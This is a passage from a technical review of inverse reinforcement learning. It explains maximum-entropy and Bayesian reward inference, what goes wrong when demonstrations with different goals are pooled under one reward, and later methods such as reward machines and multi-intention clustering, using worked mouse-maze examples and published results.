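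A large environment has too many paths to enumerate, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected counts in two passes. The backward pass is a form of soft value iteration, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The forward pass starts from the initial state and uses these probabilities to compute how often the agent is expected to visit each state.

#### Where the noise sits

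Ziebart and colleagues criticise the Bayesian likelihood for treating each choice separately. Suppose three routes from A to B are equally good. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road at first and then split. In the path model, each route has probability one third. In the action-by-action model, the two roads out of A are equally attractive, so the lone route gets 50% and the others 25% each. The action-by-action model also gives different probabilities for the return trip from B.

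*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) shows that these models lie on one scale, set by the number of steps $H$ for which a traveller chooses noisily before following the best route to the destination. Margin planning is essentially the case $H = 0$, Bayesian IRL is the case $H = 1$, and maximum-entropy IRL is the case where $H$ is infinite.

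The choice affects the size of the reward inferred from the same behavior. In the corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 2 at the water makes the mouse step right from the junction 83% of the time under the Bayesian formula but 90% if the planning is noisy too. The difference arises because two of the three moves at the port (staying, and walking into the wall) keep the mouse at the water, which raises the port's value only when the planning is noisy.

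### Random outcomes and causal entropy

The 2008 model needs an approximation when actions have uncertain outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour, and multiplied each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of the chance events along it. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later gave this formula a proper derivation. Among all distributions over paths that match the data's mean features, it is the one closest to what the environment's dynamics would produce. The log-likelihood gains a term for the chance events that does not contain $\theta$, so the fit still depends on the data only through their mean features.

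The 2008 formula has a problem when outcomes are random, because the agent must act before it knows how chance will turn out. Suppose a mouse can take a passage that always leads to a reward of 2, or a trapdoor that leads to a reward of 4 half the time and to nothing otherwise. Both are worth 2 on average. The formula averages the exponentials, so the trapdoor gets a weight of $(e^4 + 1)/2$, or 27.8, against $e^2$, or 7.4, for the passage. It predicts that the mouse will take the trapdoor 79% of the time. Rawat and Rust call this a risk-seeking bias.

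Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by changing the entropy. They count only the uncertainty in each action given what the agent has seen by then:

$$H(A \,\|\, S) = \sum_{t} H(A_t \mid S_{1:t}, A_{1:t-1})$$

Maximising this under the same feature constraint leads to the soft value iteration that Gleave and Toyer set out. The key step is to value each action at the plain average of the values of the states it may lead to. In the trapdoor example, both options now have a value of 2, so the mouse picks each with probability one half. When transitions are deterministic, the causal model and the 2008 model agree.

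The gradient is again the observed feature counts minus the expected ones, so the newer model discards the same information as the older one. Ziebart and colleagues also prove that the newer model has the smallest worst-case error, measured by log-probability, among all predictors that use only past information. The older model lacks this guarantee.

A simulation generated five flights of a helicopter trying to hover, with deliberately noisy controls. Maximum margin planning learned a poor controller from these flights, because no cost function makes a flight with the demonstrated features optimal. The controller from the causal-entropy model did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better.

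A second simulation had three agents chasing or avoiding each other on a four-by-four grid, each with its own preferences about whom to meet. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one agent's weights at a time, cycling through the three, because fitting them all together would have meant either solving a harder optimisation problem or assuming that the agents share a utility function. They could do this because the data recorded which agent made each move.

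### Twenty-five taxi drivers

For the main test of maximum-entropy IRL in 2008, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, at all times of day. The drivers covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours. The researchers matched the traces to the road network and split them into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi had stopped for long enough. They threw out roughly 30% as too short, too roundabout or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest, about 1,850 trips, and tested on the other 7,403.

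The decision process for the road network had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each possible move at an intersection. Twenty-two features described a route's miles by road type, by speed and by number of lanes, and its number of turns of each kind.

Each trip had its own destination, which the researchers built in as a state where costs stop. They assumed that the weights do not depend on the destination, so that one $\theta$ could be learned from all the trips. For $m$ trips the log-likelihood is

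$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(\theta \cdot f_i - \log Z_i(\theta)\big)$$

where $Z_i$ sums over routes from the start of trip $i$ to its end. The fit therefore uses the total of the 22 feature counts, and the list of starting points and destinations. It does not use the driver's identity or the date. Ziebart and colleagues describe the result as the drivers' "collective utility function".

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compares its model with the fastest route, maximum margin planning, and the action-by-action likelihood of Bayesian IRL. For the Bayesian IRL likelihood, it scores both the most likely route and the lowest-cost route under the learned costs.

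| Model | Share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-by-action, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-by-action, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model's lead is statistically significant on every measure. Based on the gap in log-probability, it typically gave the driver's actual route almost three times the probability that the action-by-action model did. Its 78.79% score is a share of distance, although Rawat and Rust write that the model correctly predicted nearly 80% of paths. By the stricter measure, it came close to the driver's route on just over half of the trips.

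The other half may be due to differences in what drivers want, changes in what one driver wants at different hours, missing features, or inconsistent behaviour. The study cannot separate these because the researchers did not fit and compare a $\theta$ for each driver or each time of day. They suggested personalising recommendations by observing a single user, and left time of day and weather to future work, with the example of a road that drivers avoid only at rush hour. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues on the same 25 drivers, makes the utilities depend on context. That handles a change in preference if somebody has recorded what it depends on.

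The model can also infer an unknown destination. If a driver has gone from A to B, the probability of each possible destination is proportional to its prior probability times $Z_{B \to \text{dest}} / Z_{A \to \text{dest}}$. This ratio is small if B is an unlikely place to pass through on the way there. So the 2008 method could already infer a hidden variable for each trip, the destination, but $\theta$ stayed fixed.

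How well the 2008 algorithm learns $\theta$ is less clear. Snoswell and colleagues proved that it computes some expected feature counts incorrectly, and they wrote an exact version. They ran each algorithm 50 times on 50 demonstrations in a small grid with slippery ice. Planning with the learned reward instead of the true one lost 55 in value for the exact algorithm and 634 for the 2008 one.

Snoswell and colleagues then tested taxi routes, using 19,359 trips from the 442 cabs of Porto. The exact algorithm predicted routes best, but the 2008 algorithm did much worse than assuming the shortest route. This seems at odds with the Pittsburgh results, possibly because the Pittsburgh researchers considered only a limited set of reasonably good routes when fitting the model. Snoswell and colleagues also fitted one set of weights to all 442 cabs.

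### Larger functions, usually still one

A weighted sum of 22 features is a very simple reward, and most of the later work went into replacing it. Rawat and Rust describe the main steps. Guided cost learning (2016) uses a neural network for the reward and estimates the expected counts from sampled behaviour, so it can handle continuous movements such as a robot's. Generative adversarial imitation learning (2016) trains one network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and a second to produce behaviour that the first mistakes for the expert's. Adversarial IRL (2018) splits the first network in two, so that one part can serve as a reward in new environments. In their standard forms, all three pool the demonstrations and fit one function to them.

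Barnes and colleagues tested how much a bigger function helps. They fitted route preferences to Google Maps trips in a set of metropolitan areas and measured how often the predicted driving route exactly matched the real one. Their baseline, travel time plus hand-made penalties, matched 42.7% of the time.

| Reward | Margin | Bayesian | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
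| Neural network | 42.4% | 46.2% | 45.4% |
| Sparse linear | 48.5% | 49.0% | 49.2% |
| Neural network plus sparse linear | 46.8% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

Going from the simplest reward to the richest adds about five percentage points under either likelihood, while the choice of likelihood makes little difference. The best model still misses about half of the routes.

Barnes and colleagues fit a separate reward function for each geographic region, using the trips in that region. The trips were de-identified, so they could not have fitted a reward to each traveller. Someone who takes the motorway on Mondays and the coast road on Sundays contributes both trips to the same regional function.

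Rawat and Rust describe one exception, a 2026 study that applies adversarial IRL to readers of serialised fiction and allows for unobserved differences between them. Allowing for those differences requires a likelihood, or something like it, with more than one reward.

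## What one fitted reward means when the goals differed

An agent makes 20 choices between water and home. Each choice is a single step with no consequences for later ones, so the agent has nothing to plan, and the Boltzmann policy reduces to

$$P(\text{water}) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{e^{\theta}+1}$$

where $\theta$ is the reward for water minus the reward for home. In its first ten choices, the agent picks water nine times. In its last ten, it picks home nine times.

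Suppose we fit one $\theta$ to all 20 choices, 10 of water and 10 of home. The likelihood is highest when the predicted probability of water equals its observed share, one half, so $\theta = 0$ and the log-likelihood is 20 log 0.5, or −13.9. Fitting each half separately gives $\theta = \log 9$, about 2.2, for the early choices and −2.2 for the late ones, and raises the log-likelihood to 18 log 0.9 + 2 log 0.1, or −6.5.

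Extra parameters never make the fit worse, so a fair comparison has to penalize them, as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does. For $k$ parameters, $n$ choices and a log-likelihood of $\log L$, the BIC is $k \log n - 2 \log L$, and lower is better.

| Model | Fitted $\theta$ | Parameters | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One $\theta$ | 0 | 1 | −13.9 | 30.7 |
| One $\theta$ for each half | 2.2, then −2.2 | 2 | −6.5 | 19.0 |
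| The same, with the switch time also fitted | 2.2, then −2.2 | 3 | −6.5 | 22.0 |
| One $\theta$ for each choice | grows without limit | 20 | 0 | 59.9 |

A model with two rewards does much better than a model with one, even if the researcher has to find when the reward switched. A model that lets the reward change at every choice fits all the data perfectly but ranks last.

An agent that is indifferent between water and home and chooses by coin toss will also pick each about ten times, which gives a fitted $\theta$ of about 0. The single fit can't show whether the agent was indifferent or changed its mind. This matters for predicting the next choice, because the coin-tosser goes home half the time and the agent that changed its mind goes home nine times in ten. Only the order of the choices distinguishes them. If the coin-tosser picks water five times in each half, the two-reward model has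 a BIC of 33.7, and the single-reward model has a lower one. A reversal at least as lopsided as the one above, in either direction, would occur in about one in 4,300 sets of 20 coin tosses.

### The closest single reward

Statisticians have a general result about fitting a model that cannot be right. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, presents it with a reference to a 1982 paper by Halbert White. As the data grow, the maximum-likelihood estimate settles on the parameter whose predictions $f_\theta$ are closest to the true distribution $g$, where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

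$$D_{KL}(g \,\|\, f_\theta) = \sum_x g(x) \log \frac{g(x)}{f_\theta(x)}$$

If each visit to the maze comes from a mouse with one goal with probability $w$ and from a mouse with another goal with probability $1 - w$, then $g$ is a mixture of the two behaviours with those weights. The fitted reward is the one that produces the behaviour closest to this mixture.

Fitting one reward to all the choices is different from averaging the two rewards. Suppose the agent makes 40 choices, 30 with $\theta = 2.2$ and 10 with $\theta = -2.2$, again following its preference nine times in ten. It picks water 28 times, so the pooled fit is log(28/12), or 0.85. The weighted average of the two rewards is 1.1, and neither value was the agent's reward at any time.

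With two options and one parameter, the mixture is a Boltzmann policy. The closest single reward therefore reproduces the totals exactly, and no test on the totals could reveal the change. With more options, the single reward can predict behaviour that no demonstrator showed. Suppose a mouse can go straight to any of the three places in the corridor, and the reward is $\theta$ times the place's position, which is −1 for home, 0 for the junction and 1 for the port. $\theta$ is 3 in half the visits and −3 in the other half. About 95% of the visits then end at home or the port, and 5% at the junction. The average position is 0, so the pooled fit is $\theta = 0$, which predicts that a third of visits end at the junction.

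A richer reward would correct the prediction but still misdescribe the mice. With a separate value for each place, one reward matches the pooled totals exactly by making home and the port equally attractive and the junction worse by 2.3. A mouse with this reward would like being at home as much as being at the water, which was not true of any mouse in the data.

Collecting more visits doesn't help. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound on the distance between the true and fitted behaviour. The terms due to sampling shrink in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of visits, but the term measuring how far the best available model lies from the truth does not depend on $n$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the related point that a reward remains well defined when the agent did not follow the assumed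 decision model, but need not be the agent's own.

Methods that assume perfect choices fail more abruptly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* considers an expert whose reward changes partway through a recording. Ng and Russell's condition requires one reward that makes the behaviour optimal in every state, and in this case either no reward satisfies it or only the zero reward does. The paper therefore cuts the trajectory into segments and fits each one separately, which takes about nine milliseconds per segment. It demonstrates this on the video game Snake.

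### Change that looks like noise

Many IRL models have a rationality parameter $\beta$, which is the same as $\alpha$ in the Bayesian model. Only the product $\beta\theta$ affects behaviour, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so a noisier agent looks just like an agent with a smaller reward. A researcher could instead fix $\theta$ at 1 or −1 and fit $\beta$ to the 20 choices. This gives $\beta = 0$, which means the agent chose uniformly at random, but it actually followed its current preference 18 times out of 20.

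Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) produced this effect in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, using a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a flawless demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table, the robot's probabilities concentrated on the right $\theta$ and on high values of $\beta$. A person's clumsier demonstration of the same goal gave the right $\theta$ with a lower $\beta$. The model had no feature for distance from the person's body. After a flawless demonstration of keeping the cup away from the body, the probabilities spread almost evenly over all values of $\theta$ and concentrated on the lowest values of $\beta$.

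In Bobu and colleagues' approach, the robot can stop and ask for help if $\beta$ is low for every $\theta$. $\beta$ would also be low for a person who gave demonstrations with opposite goals, but the robot cannot tell from a low $\beta$ whether the cause was a missing feature, a change of goal or carelessness. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently flexible model may explain each input fairly well, so that the mistake looks like slight noise.

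*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) covers the opposite case, where the goal stays the same and the noise changes. People demonstrate a task without guidance, then again after being told to attend to features their first demonstrations left unclear. The paper argues that pooling the two batches under one model is wrong by construction. It keeps a single $\theta$ and gives each batch its own $\beta$ for each feature.

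Whether to let $\beta$ or $\theta$ vary is therefore an assumption that we can only sometimes test with the data. A negative $\beta$ would mean preferring worse options, so models normally rule it out. Lower attention (a smaller $\beta$) can then weaken a preference for water but cannot turn it into a preference for home, so the 20 choices must involve a change in $\theta$. If the agent had instead gone from picking water nine times in ten to picking it half the time, it could have lost interest in water or stopped paying attention.

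Bayesian IRL can also become too sure. Suppose the researcher starts with even odds between $\theta = 2.2$ and $\theta = -2.2$. Each choice of water multiplies the odds in favour of water by nine, and each choice of home divides them by nine. After the first ten choices, the odds are $9^8$, or about 43 million to one, that the agent prefers water. The agent then starts to prefer home, but even after five choices of home in a row, the odds still favour water by 729 to one. By the end of all 20 choices, they are back to even.

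In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in simulations that modelling a systematically biased person as rational but noisy can be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. Their simulated people had biases such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, rather than changing goals. But a researcher in the middle of the 20 choices is also worse off than one who kept the even odds.

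Pooling can even reverse a ranking. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study data in which people compare two options at a time, like the data companies collect to train chatbots. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's answer but is missing from the data, such as the day of the week. They prove that a single utility function fitted to comparisons with hidden context ranks the options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others.

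Borda count records how often an option wins, but not by how much. Suppose a mouse is thirsty 40% of the time, when water is worth 10 and home is worth 0. The rest of the time, home is worth 1 and water is worth 0. Water is worth 4 on average and home 0.6, but home wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fitted utility ranks home first. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a distribution of utilities for each option, so that a wide spread suggests hidden context. They tested this on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the method detected the conflict without being given that information.

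### What the theorems guarantee

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how wrong the decision model can be before the inferred reward is useless. Its stricter standard requires the fitted reward to rank all possible policies in the same order as the true one. The Boltzmann model meets this standard only if its sole mistake is the noise level. A weaker standard requires only that the two rewards have the same best policies. The Boltzmann model meets it if, in every state, the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A model that assumes perfect choices meets neither standard under any misspecification.

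These theorems assume one true reward, so they do not directly cover a reward that changes, but they still suggest when pooling is harmless. In the 40-choice example, we can treat the water reward as the true one and the choices from the other phase as mistakes. Water is still the most frequent choice, so the fit gets the best action right and only understates the preference. The 20 choices have no such majority. In a maze, the majority can also differ from place to place. If most mice at the junction are thirsty and most in a far passage are rested, the most frequent action follows one goal at the junction and another in the passage.

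*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no standard with a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank policies the same way. It proves that no continuous decision model, including the Boltzmann policy, can guarantee a small distance when the observed policy differs slightly from the model's prediction, because two nearly identical policies can come from rewards with opposite rankings. With $\theta = 0.01$ the agent picks water 50.25% of the time, and with $\theta = -0.01$ it picks water 49.75% of the time. Pooling two opposite goals pushes the estimate towards zero, where this happens. If one of the 20 choices had gone the other way, the fit would have been 0.2 or −0.2, so the inferred preference would have depended on which choice changed.

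Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in any environment with continuous actions, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still produce a reward error more than half of the largest possible. But constructing such a demonstrator requires changing its behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also prove that, under a condition on how smoothly behaviour responds to the reward (strong log-concavity, with constant $c$), the expected squared error in the reward is at most $2/c$ times the KL divergence between the real and the assumed behaviour.

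So the error is small if the divergence is small. For an agent with $\theta = 2.2$ that follows the opposite goal in 5% of its choices, the divergence is 0.008 and the pooled fit is 1.8. Rare lapses like these do little harm to the estimate. If the agent follows the opposite goal half the time, the divergence is 0.51 and the fit is 0. Its behavior is then far from the assumed model, and the theorem guarantees very little.

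### A fixed reward on a larger state

The main defence of the single reward is that the reward function never needs to change if the state includes enough information. A reward that depends on time, $r_t(s)$, is a fixed function of state and time, just as the water port's reward is a fixed function once the state includes the time since the last drink. In the 20-choice example, the state can include a variable that is "early" for the first ten choices and "late" for the rest. The two-reward model then becomes a single reward function that can give the same original state a different value in each phase.

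This is mathematically correct. If the researcher records the added variable and knows how it evolves, every classical method works unchanged on the larger state. For some tasks, a larger state is the only way to keep a fixed reward. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2022) cites a 2021 proof by Abel and colleagues that no reward on the original states can express these tasks.

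The most obvious drawback of letting the reward change is the number of parameters. Adding ten levels of thirst to the mouse maze raises the number of reward values from 127 to 1,270, which leaves about three of the 4,000 choices for each. Making the reward depend on the full history is infeasible, because even with only two possible observations per step, 20 steps allow over a million histories. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies rewards that vary with time and adds assumptions to resolve the ambiguity, for example that the reward switches as few times as possible.

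The researcher also needs transition probabilities for the new variable, such as how fast thirst grows and how much a drink reduces it. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that even a tiny error in the transition probabilities can leave the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one, though they add that restricting the possible rewards may reduce the effect.

A subtler problem is that the standard methods, when applied to the larger state, assume an agent that foresees how its own goals will change. Suppose a mouse starts at home in the corridor and has six steps. Being at the port is worth 2 in each of the first three steps, and being at home is worth 3 in each of the last three. A mouse that foresees this change arrives at the port at step 2, leaves at once and is home by step 4, for a total of 11. A mouse that doesn't foresee it stays at the port through step 3 and gets home at step 5,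 for a total of 10. Applied to the second mouse, the standard methods would probably overestimate how much it values water, because it stayed at the port longer.

The defence fails when nobody recorded the variable, because the researcher then cannot tell which part of the larger state the agent was in. Time is always available as a substitute, but it works only if every agent changes on the same schedule. Suppose half the agents switch from water to home after the fifth of 20 choices and the other half after the fifteenth. A reward that depends on time is then 2.2 for choices 1 to 5, 0 for choices 6 to 15, and −2.2 for choices 16 to 20. This fit implies that the agents were indifferent during the middle ten choices, but none of them were.

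### Inferring a reward that depends on history

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) put the larger-state argument into practice in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*. A non-Markovian reward depends on more than the current state. In one of their tasks, an agent is rewarded for reaching an office only if it has picked up coffee on the way and not stepped on any decorations. They cite an earlier finding that ordinary IRL does badly on such tasks and often returns no reward at all.

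A reward machine represents the reward using a few internal states. Each place in the environment has a label, such as "coffee" or "office". When the agent enters a place, the machine reads the label, gives a reward and perhaps moves to another internal state. The coffee task needs three internal states. Each pair of place and internal state is an ordinary Markov state, so the reward on these pairs is fixed. The machine keeps only the part of the history that matters for the reward. Some later mouse models add recent history to the state for a similar purpose.

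Each recorded action comes with the sequence of labels that the expert had seen by then. To score a candidate machine, the algorithm runs the labels through it to find its internal state at each action, then solves the larger decision process and computes the Boltzmann likelihood as in Bayesian IRL. Ramachandran and Amir recommend using the average reward, but it is unclear what the average of two machines would be, so Topper and colleagues look for the most probable machine instead. They use simulated annealing, a random search that accepts many worse candidates at first and fewer as it goes on. The prior favours machines that mostly give no reward and stay in the same internal state, and the search excludes the machine that never gives any reward.

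They tested the method on three small grids, with noisy simulated experts.

| Task | Recorded runs | Expert's average reward | Learned policy's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a charger, avoid lava, dry off first if wet | 1,000 of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bring coffee to the office | 100 of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| The same, with strong coffee worth 2 and weak coffee worth 1 | 300 of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 |

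The learned policy can beat the expert because it pursues the inferred reward without the expert's noise. For the basic coffee task, the algorithm recovered the machine exactly. With two kinds of coffee, it got one transition wrong, which doesn't affect the best behaviour. For the charging task, it missed the rule that charging while wet earns nothing, because the expert rarely charged while wet. This did not lower the score because the best route on that grid avoids water. On a grid where the shortest route crossed water, the same reward would lead the agent to arrive at the charger wet.

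The success depends on the researchers having supplied the number of internal states, the possible reward values and, most importantly, the labels. Describing an agent whose goal flips when it picks up coffee takes only two internal states. If the goal instead flips after ten choices for no recorded reason, the description needs eleven states, because the machine has to count the choices.

Some reward machines can't be told apart even with unlimited data. If an agent acts differently in the same place after two label histories, those histories must lead to different internal states. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) proves that applying this test to all histories up to a certain length is enough to find a machine that implies the same behaviour as the true one. That length is the number of places times the square of the largest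 number of internal states allowed. For a robot that patrols four rooms in order on a 16-cell grid, it is 256 steps, although six were enough in practice.

In another of their examples, a robot stacks blocks and should avoid one particular arrangement. If it succeeds, it earns 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through the bad arrangement, it earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome its actions no longer affect its reward, so it behaves randomly, and a researcher watching it cannot tell success from failure. Over 1,000 machines with up to four internal states fit the behaviour. Only one three-state machine fits, apart from copies with the states renamed, and it is smaller than the true machine.

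Shehab and colleagues assume that the researcher can see the labels. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) instead infers the labels together with the reward machine, but the labels still depend only on where the agent has been. Thirst can depend on other things. For example, two mice can reach the junction with identical recorded histories even if only one drank its fill the day before. A reward machine that uses only those histories has to give both mice the same reward.

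## 2011 to 2015: several rewards, first per trajectory and then within one

If nothing in the recorded history explains a change of goal, the researcher has to infer the goal from the behaviour alone. In 2011 researchers began to do this by fitting several rewards at once, along with a hidden label, called the intention, indicating which reward applies. At first each trajectory had a single label, but by 2015 the label could change from step to step.

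### One label for each trajectory

A driver may go to the shop in no hurry one day and rush to a meeting the next. If someone labelled every trip, a researcher could run ordinary IRL on each group of trips separately, as Abbeel and Ng did with their five driving styles. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) addressed recordings without labels. One of its motivating cases was surveillance in a train station, where some people have come to travel and others to pick up a passenger.

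Suppose there are $K$ rewards with parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$, and a share $\rho_j$ of the trajectories pursues reward $j$. The likelihood of the recordings is then a mixture:

$$\mathcal{L} = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \rho_j \prod_{t} \pi_{\theta_j}(a_{it} \mid s_{it})$$

The sum over intentions is inside the product over trajectories but outside the product over time. Each trajectory can therefore have any one of the $K$ intentions, but that intention cannot change partway through.

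The model learns from how choices group into trajectories. If the first ten of the 20 choices between water and home belong to one visit and the last ten to another, a mixture of two rewards has a log-likelihood of −7.9 with three parameters. This gives a BIC of 24.8, against 30.7 for the single reward. If every choice were a separate visit, the mixture would have no advantage, because it could predict only the overall share of water, which a single $\theta$ already predicts.

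Nobody can maximise this likelihood directly with ease, because the labels are missing. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used expectation-maximization (EM), an algorithm that guesses the labels, refits the parameters, and repeats. In the E step, it computes the probability $q_{ij}$ that trajectory $i$ has intention $j$, given the current parameters:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j \prod_t \pi_{\theta_j}(a_{it} \mid s_{it})}{\sum_{k} \rho_k \prod_t \pi_{\theta_k}(a_{it} \mid s_{it})}$$

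In the M step, it updates the shares and the rewards:

$$\rho_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i q_{ij}, \qquad \theta_j = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i q_{ij} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_{it} \mid s_{it})$$

The update for $\theta_j$ is the same as in single-reward IRL, except that each trajectory is weighted by $q_{ij}$. Suppose a thirsty mouse picks water 90% of the time, a rested mouse picks home 90% of the time, and thirsty and rested visits are equally common. A visit with the choices water, water, home has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 under thirst and 0.009 under rest, so the mouse was thirsty with probability 90%. In the M step, the visit gets weight 0.9 for the thirsty reward and 0.1 for the rested one.

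EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop at a poor solution. If all $K$ rewards start equal, the E step gives every trajectory the same probabilities, the M step fits the same pooled reward $K$ times, and the algorithm stays there. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues start from random values, which avoids this problem but can still lead to other poor solutions.

For the M step they wrote a new algorithm, maximum likelihood IRL, which maximizes the likelihood by gradient ascent. In its planning, the value of a state is an average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the Boltzmann policy picks each action, rather than the highest Q-value or the soft maximum used in earlier sections. Whether this recursion always converges over an infinite horizon was an open question, so they ran it for 100 iterations. Any other IRL method can replace maximum likelihood IRL in the M step, and they tried seven.

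#### Puddles and bad drivers

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tested the mixture on a 5 × 5 grid with puddles between the start and the goal. One simulated expert avoided the puddles and supplied five trajectories, and the other ignored them and supplied seven. The researchers set $K$ to 5, more than the two needed, and EM returned two distinct policies and three copies. It assigned all the unambiguous trajectories to the right expert. One trajectory could have come from either, and after the first round EM gave it a probability of 0.3 of belonging to the puddle-avoider. The researchers still had to match clusters to experts by hand.

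The second test used a simulated highway. A person drove as four characters: Safe avoids collisions and stays on the road, Student avoids collisions but doesn't mind leaving the road, Demolition hits every car but stays on the road, and Nasty hits every car and doesn't mind leaving the road. EM clustered recordings of this driving, with $K = 6$. The task was then to learn from a new recording of Student how to drive according to Student's preferences.

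Given a new trajectory, the method uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each intention and averages the rewards, weighted by those probabilities. The best policy for the averaged reward has the highest expected reward, which is also why Ramachandran and Amir average over their posterior. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compared the method with a learner that used only the new trajectory and with one that pooled all the trajectories as if they came from a single expert. Their method made much better use of the data than either. This is direct evidence that pooling demonstrations with different goals does harm, though it comes from one simulator and one person playing four roles.

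### A shared prior without clusters

The mixture assumes that goals come in a few exact kinds. Two thirsty mice in the same cluster have identical rewards, even if one is much thirstier. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, made a weaker assumption in the same year. In their model every demonstration $m$ has its own reward $\rho_m$, and all these rewards come from one distribution $\psi$, which the researcher doesn't know and has to learn as well:

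$$\psi \sim \eta, \qquad \rho_m \sim \psi, \qquad \pi_m(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(c_m\, Q^*(s,a;\rho_m)\big)$$

The prior $\eta$ represents what the researcher believes about the population before seeing any data. The estimate of a demonstration's reward depends mostly on that demonstration if it is long, and more on the others if it is short, because they are evidence of what rewards in this population tend to look like. The model uses this shared information to handle the 25,400 unknown values that one reward per trajectory requires in the mouse maze.

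Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf treat a reward as a total of 1 divided among the states, with a Dirichlet distribution as the prior over possible divisions. Their paper also mentions the Dirichlet process, which other researchers use to decide how many clusters there are, but their model does not group demonstrations or estimate a number of intentions. Fixing the total also separates the size of the reward from the noise, so only $c_m$ can account for the noise.

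One way to fit the model is to draw a population at random, draw a reward and a $c_m$ for each demonstration from it, weight the draw by the joint probability it gives to the demonstrations, and average over many draws. This is simple, but Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found it very inefficient when demonstrations were long. They also regarded the Boltzmann rule as awkward and hard to justify. Their alternative first estimates each policy from the recorded actions alone. It then computes how much value that policy loses compared with the best policy under each candidate reward, and gives more probability to rewards for which the loss is small. This version was much more efficient with longer demonstrations.

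Their main experiment drew tasks from a common distribution and recorded one 50-step demonstration of each. With 20 tasks, a version of their model that assumed one reward for all of them could still find policies better than the demonstrators' own, but the version with separate rewards did clearly better. As the number of tasks grew, the separate-reward model improved because it learned more about the population, while the single-reward model slowly got worse because each new demonstration added another goal for it to average over.

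### Leaving the number of rewards open

EM requires $K$ to be set in advance. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), Choi and Kim kept the clusters but inferred their number from the data. Their prior on the labels is a Dirichlet process. If cluster $j$ contains $n_j$ other trajectories, a trajectory joins it with probability proportional to $n_j$ and starts a new cluster with probability proportional to a constant $\alpha$. For example, if the mouse was thirsty on seven visits and rested on three, and $\alpha = 1$, the next visit has a prior probability of 7/11 of being in the thirsty cluster, 3/11 of being in the rested cluster, and 1/11 of starting a new one. These probabilities don't yet take into account what the mouse did on that visit.

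Choi and Kim state plainly that the reward does not change within a trajectory. Each trajectory has the likelihood of Bayesian IRL, and a sampler alternates between two moves:

1. For each trajectory, propose a cluster from the probabilities above. If the cluster is new, draw a reward for it from the prior. Accept the proposal with a probability equal to the trajectory's likelihood under the proposed reward divided by its likelihood under the present one, or always if the ratio exceeds 1.
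2. For each cluster, move its reward a little way up the gradient of the posterior, add some random noise, and accept or reject the result by a similar rule.

EM runs a full IRL procedure for every cluster in every round, whereas this sampler takes one small step. On a 64-cell grid, the sampler took much less computing time to converge.

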